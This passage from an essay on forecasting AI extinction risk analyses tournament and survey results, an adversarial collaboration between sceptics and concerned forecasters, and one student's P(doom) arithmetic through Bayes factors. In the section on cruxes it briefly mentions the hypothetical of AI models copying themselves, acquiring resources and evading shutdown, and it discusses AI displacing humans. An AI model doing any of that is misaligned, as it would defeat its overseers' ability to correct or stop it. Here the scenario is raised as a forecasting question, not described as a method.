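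Participants also blamed the format. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, thought the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions. He didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, and he couldn't get superforecasters who suspected AI was overhyped to look closely at recent progress. Others complained of waiting more than a week for replies in comment threads. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

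The experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 42 percent of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. They also gave higher estimates for extinction by nuclear war, with a median of 0.55 percent compared with the superforecasters' 0.074 percent. That is a ratio of 7.4, close to the ratio of 7.9 for AI. If experts give much higher estimates than superforecasters whatever the hazard, the gap on AI is weak evidence of how strong the arguments about AI are. Participants who gave AI a high risk also tended to give high risks for nuclear war and disease, as one would expect if they differed in how fragile they thought the world was.

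After reading the results, Alexander lowered his probability of extinction by AI from 33 percent to between 20 and 25 percent, which amounts to treating the whole tournament as evidence with a Bayes factor between a half and two thirds. He would have lowered it further, but McCluskey's account of the arguments made it harder to take the forecasts seriously. The Forecasting Research Institute later studied a smaller group. According to *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the sceptics in that group gave AI a 0.12 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the concerned participants gave it 20 percent.

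### A million-to-one change of wording

The institute also surveyed the public and varied how it asked about human extinction by 2100. When people answered in percentages, their median was 5 percent. When they answered in the form "1 in so many", after seeing examples of very unlikely events, the median was 1 in 15 million. Relative to the survival prior, the first answer implies a Bayes factor of 67 and the second about 1 in 12,000, though neither group had received any evidence about extinction.

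The format and the examples changed at the same time, so it is unclear which mattered more. A commenter on the institute's announcement thought people associate percentages with events like elections and "1 in a million" with lotteries. On that theory, people who just want to say "possible but very unlikely" pick whatever number sounds right in the format they are given.

This finding is a serious problem for anyone who defends a tiny prior by saying that it feels right, and equally for anyone whose 5 percent comes from a gut feeling. Most people seem to have no stable sense of the difference between one in a thousand and one in ten million, so we learn little from a sincere report of either. The survival prior is safer than both because it is calculated from humanity's 200,000 years of survival, and changing the wording of a question doesn't affect it.

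An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected the effect to be smaller in the tournament, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That seems likely, but a much smaller effect would still matter. If the percentage format had inflated the superforecasters' answers fivefold, that would account for the whole gap between 0.38 percent and the survival prior. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains", and that the tournament's numbers could be too high or too low.

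Individual forecasts also varied enormously around the medians. Among superforecasters, the highest probability of extinction by AI was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. Several participants answered exactly zero, which no Bayes factor can raise. About one in twenty gave 37 percent or more, and those answers alone would bring an average well above 1 percent.

### The forecasts that have come due

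By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. Members of the public did far worse. Individual forecasters failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend, so a very crude outside view was hard to improve on for most of these questions.

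But both groups underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to the actual results on three AI benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
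| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Each ratio is a Bayes factor in favour of the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters'. Their product is about 65, but multiplying them assumes that the four results are independent. If all four resulted from the same surprise, that AI improved quickly, the combined factor would be only about 4.

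The experts did worse than the superforecasters when technological progress fell short of forecasts. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts seem to have expected faster change in general, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology.

These misses weaken the case for the superforecasters' low extinction figures, which rested partly on AI having always taken longer than enthusiasts predicted. On these questions, that base rate pointed in the wrong direction. Events given a 2.3 percent chance should happen about once in 43 tries, so the olympiad result could be bad luck, but four misses in the same direction are harder to explain that way. If superforecasters were this surprised by AI within three years, their 0.0001 percent for extinction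 by 2030 deserves little trust as a precise number.

In the superforecasters' defence, the Forecasting Research Institute found practically no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk. Early results are also more likely to count against people who expect slow progress, because a fast development can prove them wrong at once, while it can take years to show that people who expect fast progress are wrong. One of the next questions to be resolved is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent. If he does, the result will favour the experts by a factor of 9, and if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by a factor of less than 1.1.

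The forecasts that assume AGI help show how much the misses matter. A superforecaster who now accepts that AGI will arrive by 2070 should, on the group's own figures, move from 0.225 percent to about 1 percent, or somewhat higher if AGI comes much earlier. Moving to 1 percent would raise the implied Bayes factor to 13. Going much further means rejecting the group's judgment of what AGI would do to people, which none of the 38 questions tested. The accuracy check is therefore a good reason to raise their figure severalfold, but not to replace it with 10 percent.

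### The expert panel of 2026

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the institute's regular surveys of computer scientists, economists, other experts, superforecasters and the public. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked about catastrophe under different rates of AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030.

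The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 as 2 percent if progress is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. In odds, that is a difference of a little over five times. An earlier survey found that the average expert gave a rapid scenario a 23 percent chance by 2030, according to *Introducing LEAP*. If every other path were as safe as the slow one, the overall risk would be roughly

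*0.23 × 10% + 0.77 × 2% = 3.8%*

Evidence that progress will be rapid could raise this mixture to at most 10 percent. If a quarter of such catastrophes ended in extinction, as the 2022 experts' medians suggest, the extinction risk in the rapid scenario would be 2.5 percent. That implies a factor of about 35, close to the 40 implied by the AI experts in 2022.

Even the 10 percent is lower than the 12 percent that AI experts gave in 2022, when the question assumed nothing about speed. The two figures come from different people, so the difference doesn't show that experts have become less worried. The 2022 figure came from 30 volunteers for a long tournament about existential risk, who were probably more worried than most of their colleagues.

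The panel's superforecasters gave a median probability of 70 percent that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 62 percent for the experts. Some forecasters wrote that they expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. The same hope that people will recover from failures kept the superforecasters' estimate low when they reviewed Carlsmith's premises.

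### A survey of people already worried

People who work on preventing existential catastrophe give much higher numbers. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, gave their probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25 percent and the mean was 34 percent. Against the survival prior, 25 percent implies a factor of about 450, though the question included disempowerment. One respondent put extinction itself below 10 percent, which would imply a factor of less than 150.

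These respondents probably know the arguments better than any other group surveyed, but they were at the summit because the arguments had already convinced them. None of them answered below 5 percent, whereas at least one participant in twenty in the 2022 tournament put extinction by AI at one in a million or less. A group selected for concern would report a high median whether or not the danger was real, so the median alone has a Bayes factor close to 1.

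Selection affects the superforecasters too, though less obviously. They earned the title on questions that mostly resolved within two years, where expecting little change is usually a good strategy. People chosen for doing well on such questions would probably give low probabilities of extinction even in a century when that strategy would fail.

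## An eight-week attempt to close the gap between sceptics and the concerned

Participants in the 2022 tournament had little time to discuss each of its 59 questions. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller project about AI alone, with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports that after eight weeks, the median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 percent among the eleven "concerned" participants and 0.12 percent among the eleven "sceptics".

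The survival prior for those 77 years is 0.077 percent, so the two forecasts imply Bayes factors of about 320 and 1.6.

The study counted as an existential catastrophe either human extinction or a collapse, starting before 2100, that kept the world economy below $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars) or the population below one million for at least a million years. This definition is close enough to extinction to make the survival prior a fair comparison. But it leaves out futures in which AI takes control and keeps people alive, and a commenter on the institute's announcement thought it covered only about a quarter of the existential risk from an AI takeover.

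Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts, and all eleven had put the chance of extinction by AI below 1 percent in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. The institute found them through Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and the wider effective altruism community. Participants argued on an online forum and met an opponent by video every two weeks. On these calls, each had to summarise the other's view before they looked for questions whose answers might change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

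The concerned group's median forecast started at 25 percent and the sceptics' at 0.10 percent. The concerned group's odds changed by a factor of 0.75 and the sceptics' by 1.2, and even these small changes may have had little to do with the discussions. OpenAI had released GPT-4 only weeks earlier, and three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts attributed the change to the reaction of the public and policymakers. One of these three went from 60 to 30 percent, a Bayes factor of about 0.29. Another of the six had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, the reference class behind Freitas-Groff's highest figures.

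Opponents in other fields don't often convert each other either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars whether such projects had changed anyone's beliefs. About 34 percent said yes, 24 percent said no, and 41 percent said it was complicated.

The sceptics' failure to change their minds is weak evidence that the arguments are bad, because the institute had picked people who had already heard many of them and stayed unconvinced. Such people would probably resist good arguments too. One commenter replied that the tournament's superforecasters, who weren't selected for their views on AI, had not changed their views much either. That is a fair point, though they had far less time to spend on the subject. The concerned group was selected for its views just as much as the sceptics were. Each group also had only eleven people, so one or two changes of mind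 could shift a median.

### What the two groups disagreed about

If both groups had started from the survival prior, the concerned would have to think the evidence for catastrophe multiplies the odds by 320, and the sceptics by only 1.6. If they had given the evidence equal weight, their prior odds would have to differ about 200-fold. Nobody asked participants for a forecast that set the arguments aside, so we can't tell exactly how much of the gap comes from their priors and how much from how they weigh the evidence.

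Misunderstanding seems to explain little of the disagreement. At the end, participants listed the best arguments for both sides, and each group described the other's case much as the other group did. Both groups said, for example, that the sceptics thought it would be hard to kill everyone and that the case for danger was mostly theoretical. Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against misunderstanding as the explanation. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger said that nothing suggested 1,000 hours of discussion would have produced agreement.

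A commenter noticed that the sceptics' summary of the opposing case left out the claim that *survival* requires many things to go right, which was Soares's objection to Carlsmith's six premises. The report quotes only one concerned participant making that claim, so the omission may not mean much.

Sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to large mammals on most continents when a more intelligent species arrived. In Freitas-Groff's figures, basing the prior on displaced species instead of past centuries multiplies the prior odds by about 140, which would account for most of a 200-fold gap. The comparison is rough, because his priors cover fifty years and assume that superhuman AI already exists.

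The concerned group gave weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems. Participants considered a scenario in which, by 2030, there was a theoretical solution to the alignment problem (how to make AI pursue the goals people intend) that most people who had thought carefully about it agreed should work. The median concerned participant's forecast would then fall from 25 to 2 percent, a Bayes factor of about 1/16, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change. Sceptics are at least consistent if they discount reassuring theory as well as alarming theory.

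A commenter wondered whether the concerned group trusts long arguments in general or only about AI, since the second would look like special pleading. Another suggested that the difference comes from the positions themselves, because people who predict a break with the past have to explain why, while those who expect continuity can point to the record. That seems right, so reliance on theory is a poor guide to who is biased.

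### The gap over a thousand years

Sceptics and concerned participants both thought it about 90 percent likely that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450. Sceptics argued that a "long tail" of important tasks would still need people and that AI's physical abilities would lag behind. They also gave a 20 percent chance that people would develop such AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with the concerned group's 4 percent.

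At a participant's suggestion, the institute also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10. The last column of the table shows the concerned group's odds divided by the sceptics'.

| Outcome caused by AI | Sceptics | Concerned | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 208 |
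| Over 60% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 1% | 32% | 47 |
| Any outcome in the wider set, by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 6.5 |
| Any outcome in the wider set, within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 1.6 |

The gap nearly disappears over a thousand years, and Karger concluded from this that the groups disagree strongly about timing. However, the last row changes both the period and the outcome. Widening the range of outcomes alone cuts the ratio from 208 to 6.5, and lengthening the period then cuts it to 1.6. Timing is part of the disagreement, but a larger part is whether an AI disaster would cause human extinction.

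The sceptics therefore doubted extinction much more than they doubted that AI would matter. One wrote that AIs "could (and likely will) eventually have massive power". A member of the group later commented on Astral Codex Ten that the sceptics broadly agreed that even a risk of 0.1 to 1 percent was frighteningly high, and that the risks rise substantially over longer periods. Humanity's survival record supports a low figure only for the first row of the table, and gives little reason to doubt the sceptics' 7.6 percent for the wider set, which includes disasters that people would survive.

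### Stating a Bayes factor in advance

Most of the work went into finding cruxes, which are near-term questions whose answers would change a participant's forecast for 2100. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas. The institute turned the best into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts and four for forecasts of about an hour. For each question, participants gave the probability that the event would happen, usually by 2030, and the probability of catastrophe if it did. The researchers then used each participant's overall forecast to calculate the probability of catastrophe if the event did not happen.

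The strongest crux concerned METR, an organisation then called ARC Evals that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The question was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could devise ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown "in the wild". The report works through the answers of one pair under the aliases Yael (concerned) and Blake (sceptical). Yael gave this finding a probability of 31.5 percent, and would put catastrophe at 30.5 percent if it came and 19.4 percent if it didn't. Weighted together, these make up Yael's overall forecast:

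*0.315 × 30.5% + 0.685 × 19.4% = 22.9%*

Converting each forecast to odds gives the Bayes factor that the participant has promised to apply.

| | Forecast now | If METR reports the abilities | Bayes factor | If it does not | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yael | 22.9% | 30.5% | 1.5 | 19.4% | 0.81 |
| Blake | 0.20% | 0.22% | 1.1 | 0.196% | 0.98 |

The answers also imply a false-alarm rate, which is the chance that METR reports these abilities in worlds where catastrophe doesn't follow. For Yael, this rate is 28 percent. In worlds where catastrophe does follow, her numbers give METR a 42 percent chance of reporting them, which is 1.5 times as high. Blake's corresponding figures are 15 and 16.5 percent. Both participants have said how strong the evidence would be before knowing whether it will support them, which makes it harder to play the result down afterwards.

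Some answers show that a forecaster considers an event irrelevant to the risk of catastrophe. In the data from the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, a sceptic called Eve gives catastrophe a 3 percent chance whether or not AI contributes to a series of expensive and deadly cyberattacks, which is a Bayes factor of 1.

The median sceptic would respond to METR's finding more strongly than Blake, moving from 0.1 to 1 percent, a Bayes factor of about 10. The median sceptic gave the finding only a 1 percent chance. If AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, the median sceptic would go no higher than 1.3 percent, a factor of 13. Reaching 10 percent from 0.1 takes a factor of 111. Two independent findings with Bayes factors of 10 each would almost be enough, but the study didn't cover combinations, and alarming findings about AI would probably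 be correlated.

### How much the best cruxes would close the gap

Yael and Blake differ by 22.7 percentage points. The gap would grow to about 30 points if METR reported the abilities, because Yael would move further than Blake, and shrink to 19 if it did not. Rosenberg and colleagues put the chance of such a report at 22 percent, the average of the pair's probabilities, and calculated an expected gap of 21.5 points. The best crux would therefore close about 5 percent of the gap on average. It was also the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant.

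A figure this small doesn't show that the participants were stubborn. People with consistent probabilities can't expect new evidence to raise or lower their forecast on average, because they would then have reason to change it already. Yael's own probabilities still give an average forecast of 22.9 percent after METR's verdict. The expected gap shrinks only because Blake thinks the finding is less likely than Yael does. The gap should close by about 8 percent if Blake's 15 percent is the right probability, and not at all if Yael's 31.5 percent is.

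Measuring in percentage points also hides most of any change in the sceptics' forecasts. A move from 0.1 to 1 percent multiplies the odds by about ten but narrows a 25-point gap by less than one point.

The stated factors were not very stable. Participants answered almost the same METR question twice, once in about ten minutes and once in about an hour. The median sceptic would have moved to 0.25 percent in the quick version, a factor of 2.5, and to 1 percent in the slow one. The concerned participants disagreed about the direction of the update. Some thought the finding would mean that danger was closer, while others found it reassuring that testers had caught the problem in time.

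Many popular topics were useless as cruxes. The median member of each group would not change their forecast if American economic growth averaged 4 percent to 2030, or if the government required companies to test AI before deploying it. Apart from a question about economic growth to 2070, each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median sceptic would raise their forecast to 1 percent if the tournament's median superforecaster reached 5 percent by 2030. The median concerned participant would lower theirs to 6 percent if three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates.

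It is reasonable to follow people who may have seen new evidence, but if everyone in a group waits for the others, nobody changes their forecast. Each group also cared much less about the other's authorities than about its own. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers said the result would not affect their forecast. Because the concerned group expected to react and most sceptics did not, resolving this question was likely to widen the gap, by about 10 percent for the median pair.

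### What can be checked by late 2026

Most of these questions run to 2030, so in October 2026 it is too early to judge whether participants update as they said they would. Some can't resolve sooner, including the one about what superforecasters will believe in 2030. Others could have resolved by now, but only as a yes, because a no has to wait for the deadline. Most of the narrowing expected in the study from the METR crux would come from the concerned group becoming less worried after a no, which is not due until the end of 2030.

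Another question was about AI's skill at forecasting, and a yes would move the median sceptic's estimate to 0.2 percent. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters still lead individual bots on the FutureEval leaderboard, so the question is probably still open.

The tournament's superforecasters had expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, but it did so in 2025. Most of the sceptics came from that group, so their forecast of 2450 for AI displacing humans deserves some suspicion.

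A yes on the METR question could come at any time, but people may disagree about what counts. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement on the forum LessWrong asked whether it would be enough for an AI's remaining copies to start new ones when somebody deactivates one of them, or whether the AI would have to break into secure private computing clusters. The reader thought the latter much harder for models that need specialised hardware. One sceptic had already warned that the abilities might appear in a "Yes, but only barely" form. Someone who promised to multiply their odds by ten if the strong version appeared could fairly refuse to do so if only a weak one did.

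## One forecaster's calculation, from 2.76 to 17.42 percent

Participants in the adversarial collaboration said how far future events would move them. Liam Robins, a mathematics student at George Washington University, wrote down how far existing evidence had moved him. In June 2025 he put the chance that AI would doom humanity by 2040 at 2.76 percent. A little over a year later, Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, called part of his method "completely wrong" and published a much higher figure. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI ends in disaster for humanity.)

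Over the 15 years to 2040, the survival prior is 0.015 percent, so the first forecast implies a Bayes factor of about 190. The second implies a factor of about 880 if it is read as a forecast for 2050. Most of the increase came from how Robins combined his numbers, and only a little from new evidence about AI. He is not an expert and often says so, but he published every step, so readers can see how each choice affected the result.

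### Two routes to doom

Robins based his calculation on the "Doom Train", a list of eleven reassuring claims by the podcaster Liron Shapira, who puts the chance of doom at about 50 percent. Anyone who doesn't expect doom should accept at least one of the claims. Robins merged two of them, set aside another about whether such predictions are sound reasoning, and gave the rest these probabilities.

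| Reassuring claim | June 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AGI will not arrive by 2040 | 15% | 5% |
| AI can't go far beyond human intelligence | 1% | 1% |
| AI won't be a physical threat | 1% | 1% |
| Intelligence brings moral goodness | 30% | 15% |
| AI won't try to conquer the universe | 50% | 25% |
| People can align superintelligent AI | 20% | 20% |
| People would stop a misaligned AI in time | 20% | 30% |
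| A misaligned superintelligence would spare us | 1% | 1% |
| Once AI is aligned, we will enjoy peace | 80% | 80% |
| **Resulting chance of doom** | **30.63%** | **42.22%** |

The totals don't come from one long multiplication. They come out right, to within rounding, if there are two routes to doom. On the first, a dangerous AI arrives, nobody aligns or stops it, and it doesn't spare us. In 2025 that gave

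*0.85 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.70 × 0.50 × 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.99 = 18.5%*

On the second route, AI turns out to be harmless, good or aligned (about 61 percent likely), but the future still goes badly in one in five of those cases. That adds 12.2 percentage points.

Two fifths of the 2025 total therefore came from futures in which AI did not turn against people. Robins was thinking of outcomes such as a permanent dictatorship or a war between rival AI systems, and not all of these would kill everyone. Yet he described his final figure as the chance that "you and everybody you love will be dead". He had estimated the one-in-five risk for a world with an *aligned* superintelligence, but in the totals he seems to have applied it to worlds where AI is morally good by nature or has no wish to expand.

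### Multiplying the wrong number

Robins thought a 30.63 percent chance of doom was too high, so he adjusted it for three outside considerations and called each adjustment a Bayes factor. He used 0.75 because people had often wrongly predicted the end of humanity, 0.2 because superforecasters thought AI would probably not destroy us, and 0.6 because AI developers and senior officials were acting as if there were no great danger.

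*30.63% × 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 2.76%*

The three Bayes factors multiply to 0.09. Robins multiplied the probability, 30.63 percent, by 0.09 and got 2.76 percent, but he should have multiplied the odds. The odds were 0.442, and multiplying them by 0.09 gives 0.0397. That is a probability of 3.8 percent, so the mistake lowered his answer by more than a quarter.

One commenter observed that with these factors Robins could only have ended up between 0 and 9 percent, whatever he thought of the eleven claims. That is true of his arithmetic, which would have reduced even certainty of doom to 9 percent. If the factors are applied to the odds instead, an initial estimate of 90 percent falls to 45 percent, and one of 99 percent falls only to 90 percent.

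The commenter's main criticism still holds after the correction. The factors mattered far more than the eleven claims, and the commenter guessed that Robins might have chosen larger or smaller factors if his own analysis had given a different result. Before he began, Robins had believed the risk was between 1 and 5 percent, and he warned readers that getting a result in the middle of that range was a red flag for confirmation bias. Later that June he halved the probability that AI won't try to conquer the universe. This raised his initial estimate by seven percentage points, to 37.5 percent, but raised his final figure by only about half a point, to 3.38 percent.

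In July 2025 Robins defended the factors against Shapira in *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*. Shapira said that anybody could add more factors, and suggested that mass extinctions keep happening on Earth as one. Robins answered that this might be evidence of extinction at some point in the next thousand years, but hardly of extinction by one particular cause in the next twenty. Shapira also found it interesting that the result matched Robins's gut feeling of 3 percent. Robins replied that he had already been thinking along these lines, so the considerations had produced the gut feeling and not the reverse.

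By the end of the conversation, Robins had changed the factors to 0.8, 0.4 and 0.7. Their product is 0.224, two and a half times the old one. He said the change raised his forecast from 3 to 8 percent, though applying the new factors to the odds would have given 12 percent. His forecast more than doubled in an hour of friendly questioning, which shows that it depends heavily on numbers he had no firm way of choosing.

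### The same evidence counted twice

Multiplying the three factors assumes that each adds information the others don't. But superforecasters know that earlier predictions of doom failed and that AI companies are pressing ahead. If their low estimates already reflect both facts, the 0.2 includes the other two factors, and we should multiply the odds by 0.2 instead of 0.09. This gives 8.1 percent, more than twice the corrected figure.

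The third factor also overlaps with the eleven claims. Robins gave a 20 percent chance that people would stop a misaligned AI in time, partly because AI companies don't "have a death wish". He then lowered the total because developers and officials are "not suicidal" and would presumably pull the plug if they expected to die. If the 20 percent already includes the developers' wish to live, he should lower the total only for what their conduct reveals about the danger itself.

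The 0.2 also relies on a mistake about how the forecasters were chosen. A factor of 0.2 means that superforecasters would give such low figures five times as often in worlds that survive AI as in worlds that don't. Robins based it on the 0.12 percent from the adversarial collaboration, believing that nearly all the superforecasters there had turned out to be sceptics. But another commenter pointed out that the Forecasting Research Institute had picked the sceptics because they were sceptical. Such a group would report a low number in either kind of world, so its figure has a Bayes factor close to 1. The wider 2022 tournament, where superforecasters gave a median of 0.38 percent, would have been better evidence.

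### Starting inside or outside

Robins called the 30.63 percent his prior and treated the outside view as evidence that corrected it. Optimists about AI usually start from the survival record and ask how far the specific argument should raise the probability. Bayes' rule gives the same answer in either order, provided each piece of evidence is counted once and given the same weight in both.

Robins's outside considerations divide the odds of doom by 11, a much smaller reduction than starting from the survival prior. Someone who starts from that prior needs the specific argument to multiply the odds by about 2,900 to reach Robins's initial estimate of 30.63 percent.

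The gap is so large because Robins's "prior" contains no base rate. It is his judgement of a specific argument, made without using any historical record. A doctor might similarly judge from a rash that a patient has a 30 percent chance of having a certain disease, then learn that the disease affects one person in 100,000. If she hadn't already allowed for its rarity, a correction of 0.75 would be far too small.

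But unlike the doctor's base rate, which comes from patients like the one in front of her, the survival record comes from centuries without advanced AI. Its weight should depend on how likely this century is to resemble them, and a mixture prior lets a forecaster state that probability explicitly. Giving Robins's picture and the survival prior equal weight yields 15.3 percent, and reducing his picture's weight to one tenth yields 3.1 percent.

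Robins's faulty arithmetic amounted to a mixture of this kind. Multiplying a probability by 0.09 is the same as giving it 9 percent of the weight and giving the rest to a hypothesis with no risk. So 2.76 percent is a coherent forecast for someone who thinks the whole picture has a 9 percent chance of being right. But he never argued for that weight, and it is much harsher than anything he wrote about the eleven claims.

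### Averaging with the superforecasters

In 2026 Robins dropped two of the factors and replaced the third with a weighted average of the superforecasters' forecast and his own. The superforecasters now gave a 0.88 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's survey that year. He thought they deserved more trust than he did, but also that they had badly underestimated AI progress and had earned their reputation on short-run questions. He knew of no established rule for combining the two forecasts, so he gave theirs a weight of 60 percent and his own 40 percent, a choice he called largely arbitrary.

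*0.4 × 42.22% + 0.6 × 0.88% = 17.42%*

His own estimate supplies 16.9 of the 17.4 percentage points. With this rule and these weights, the superforecasters' low number can reduce the result only by taking weight from his own estimate, so he would still have reached 16.9 percent if they had said one in a billion.

Robins described the 60 percent weight as a reduction from the 80 percent he gave the superforecasters in 2025. In 2025 he actually applied their view by multiplying his probability by 0.2, which is the same as averaging it with zero and giving zero 80 percent of the weight. The table starts from his 42.22 percent and shows what different ways of using the superforecasters' view would have produced. The last column gives the implied Bayes factor for the 24 years to 2050.

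| Rule | Superforecasters' weight or factor | Result | Implied factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the log odds | 80% | 2.1% | 89 |
| Average the log odds | 60% | 4.9% | 220 |
| Average the probabilities | 80% | 9.1% | 420 |
| Multiply the odds | 0.2 | 12.8% | 610 |
| Average the probabilities | 60% | 17.4% | 880 |

With the weights fixed at 60 and 40, switching from one average to the other cuts the forecast from 17.4 to 4.9 percent. New evidence had a much smaller effect. The full 2025 method, including its mistake, would have turned 42.22 percent into 3.8 percent, barely above the previous year's 3.38 percent.

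Averaging probabilities makes sense when forecasts come from rival accounts of the world, only one of which can be right. If Robins's account has a 40 percent chance of being correct and the superforecasters' has a 60 percent chance, the total probability is the average of their forecasts, weighted by those chances. Averaging log odds makes sense when forecasters have much the same evidence, but some overestimate its strength and others underestimate it.

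Averaging log odds also has an advantage when new evidence arrives. Suppose Robins and the superforecasters agree that some event has a Bayes factor of 3. Averaging their log odds gives 13.5 percent whether they update before or after combining. With probabilities, the order matters. Updating the combined 17.42 percent gives 38.8 percent, but updating each forecast first and then averaging gives 29.0 percent. The two results match only if Robins also raises his own weight from 40 to about 55 percent, because his view made the event more likely than theirs did. Anyone who averages probabilities has to revise the weights as evidence comes in.

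On the other hand, a single forecast very close to zero can dominate an average of log odds, as it could among Freitas-Groff's reference classes. Robins's reasons also fit the average of probabilities better. He suspects that the superforecasters systematically neglect AI risk, and if they do, their forecast should not dominate the result. The weakest part of his calculation is the 40 percent weight he gives his own estimate. The superforecasters could be wrong without Robins being right, and he admits that he chose several of his probabilities on "vibes". If he gave his own estimate only 20 percent and gave the other 20 percent to an account with a 10 percent risk, the average would fall to 11 percent.

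### Two different events

The two numbers that Robins averaged also measure different things. The superforecasters estimated the chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, an event most people could survive. Robins's "doom" includes futures in which nobody has to die. In the 2026 post he says that some people use the word only for extinction and others for any drastic and irreversible loss. He advises being clear about which is meant, but doesn't say which his own number covers.

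If doom means extinction, the superforecasters' figure of 0.88 percent is too high to use. In the 2022 tournament, their median for extinction by AI was 18 percent of their median for an AI catastrophe. Applying that ratio would lower the figure to about 0.16 percent. Robins's average would then fall only from 17.4 to 17.0 percent, but the average of log odds would drop from 4.9 to 1.8 percent.

If doom includes permanent loss of control, the superforecasters' figure may be too low. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration, most of them superforecasters, gave 7.6 percent for a wide set of bad outcomes from AI by 2100. Because that period is longer, the figure is only a generous upper guess for 2050. Using it would raise Robins's average to 21.4 percent and the average of log odds to 16.5 percent. Much of the apparent conflict between the two rules comes from pairing a broad forecast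 with a narrow one.

### When insiders stop being quiet

Robins now calls the factor for developers and officials "incredibly politically naive". People in power can overlook a danger, or see it and stay silent to protect their careers. Developers may think the benefits are worth the risk, or may want to stop but feel trapped in a race. A government official who commented on the first post had already advised him to ignore the point entirely.

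The insiders had also become more vocal. Robins cites warnings from Anthropic's chief executive, several AI incidents in 2026, and a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called for government help in pacing progress. He therefore removed the factor, so his calculation no longer counts the insiders' views as evidence in either direction.

Even if their silence had been evidence of safety, that would not be enough. Suppose insiders stay calm 90 percent of the time in safe worlds and 54 percent in doomed ones, which gives his factor of 0.6. They then raise the alarm 10 percent of the time in safe worlds and 46 percent in doomed ones, so an alarm has a Bayes factor of 4.6 and would raise a probability of 42.22 percent to 77 percent.

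Robins can avoid that conclusion if insiders rarely speak up even when they are frightened. If they raise an alarm in 1 percent of safe worlds and 5 percent of doomed ones, silence has a factor of 0.96, which barely changes the estimate, but an alarm still has a factor of 5. So his explanation for the earlier silence is a good reason to drop the 0.6, but not to ignore the warnings. The warnings would deserve less weight if insiders had other motives for giving them, or if Robins had already counted what prompted them in his eleven claims.

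### Could we have observed our own extinction?

One of Robins's two reasons for dropping the factor for failed predictions of doom is that most of those predictions came from cranks and religious zealots. He thinks AI warnings should be compared with those of leading experts who said their own field might cause extinction, and he accepts only one other example, nuclear weapons. That list is too short, since physicists also examined whether bombs might ignite the air and whether colliders might destroy the Earth. But half a dozen false alarms are weak evidence, so leaving them out changes little.

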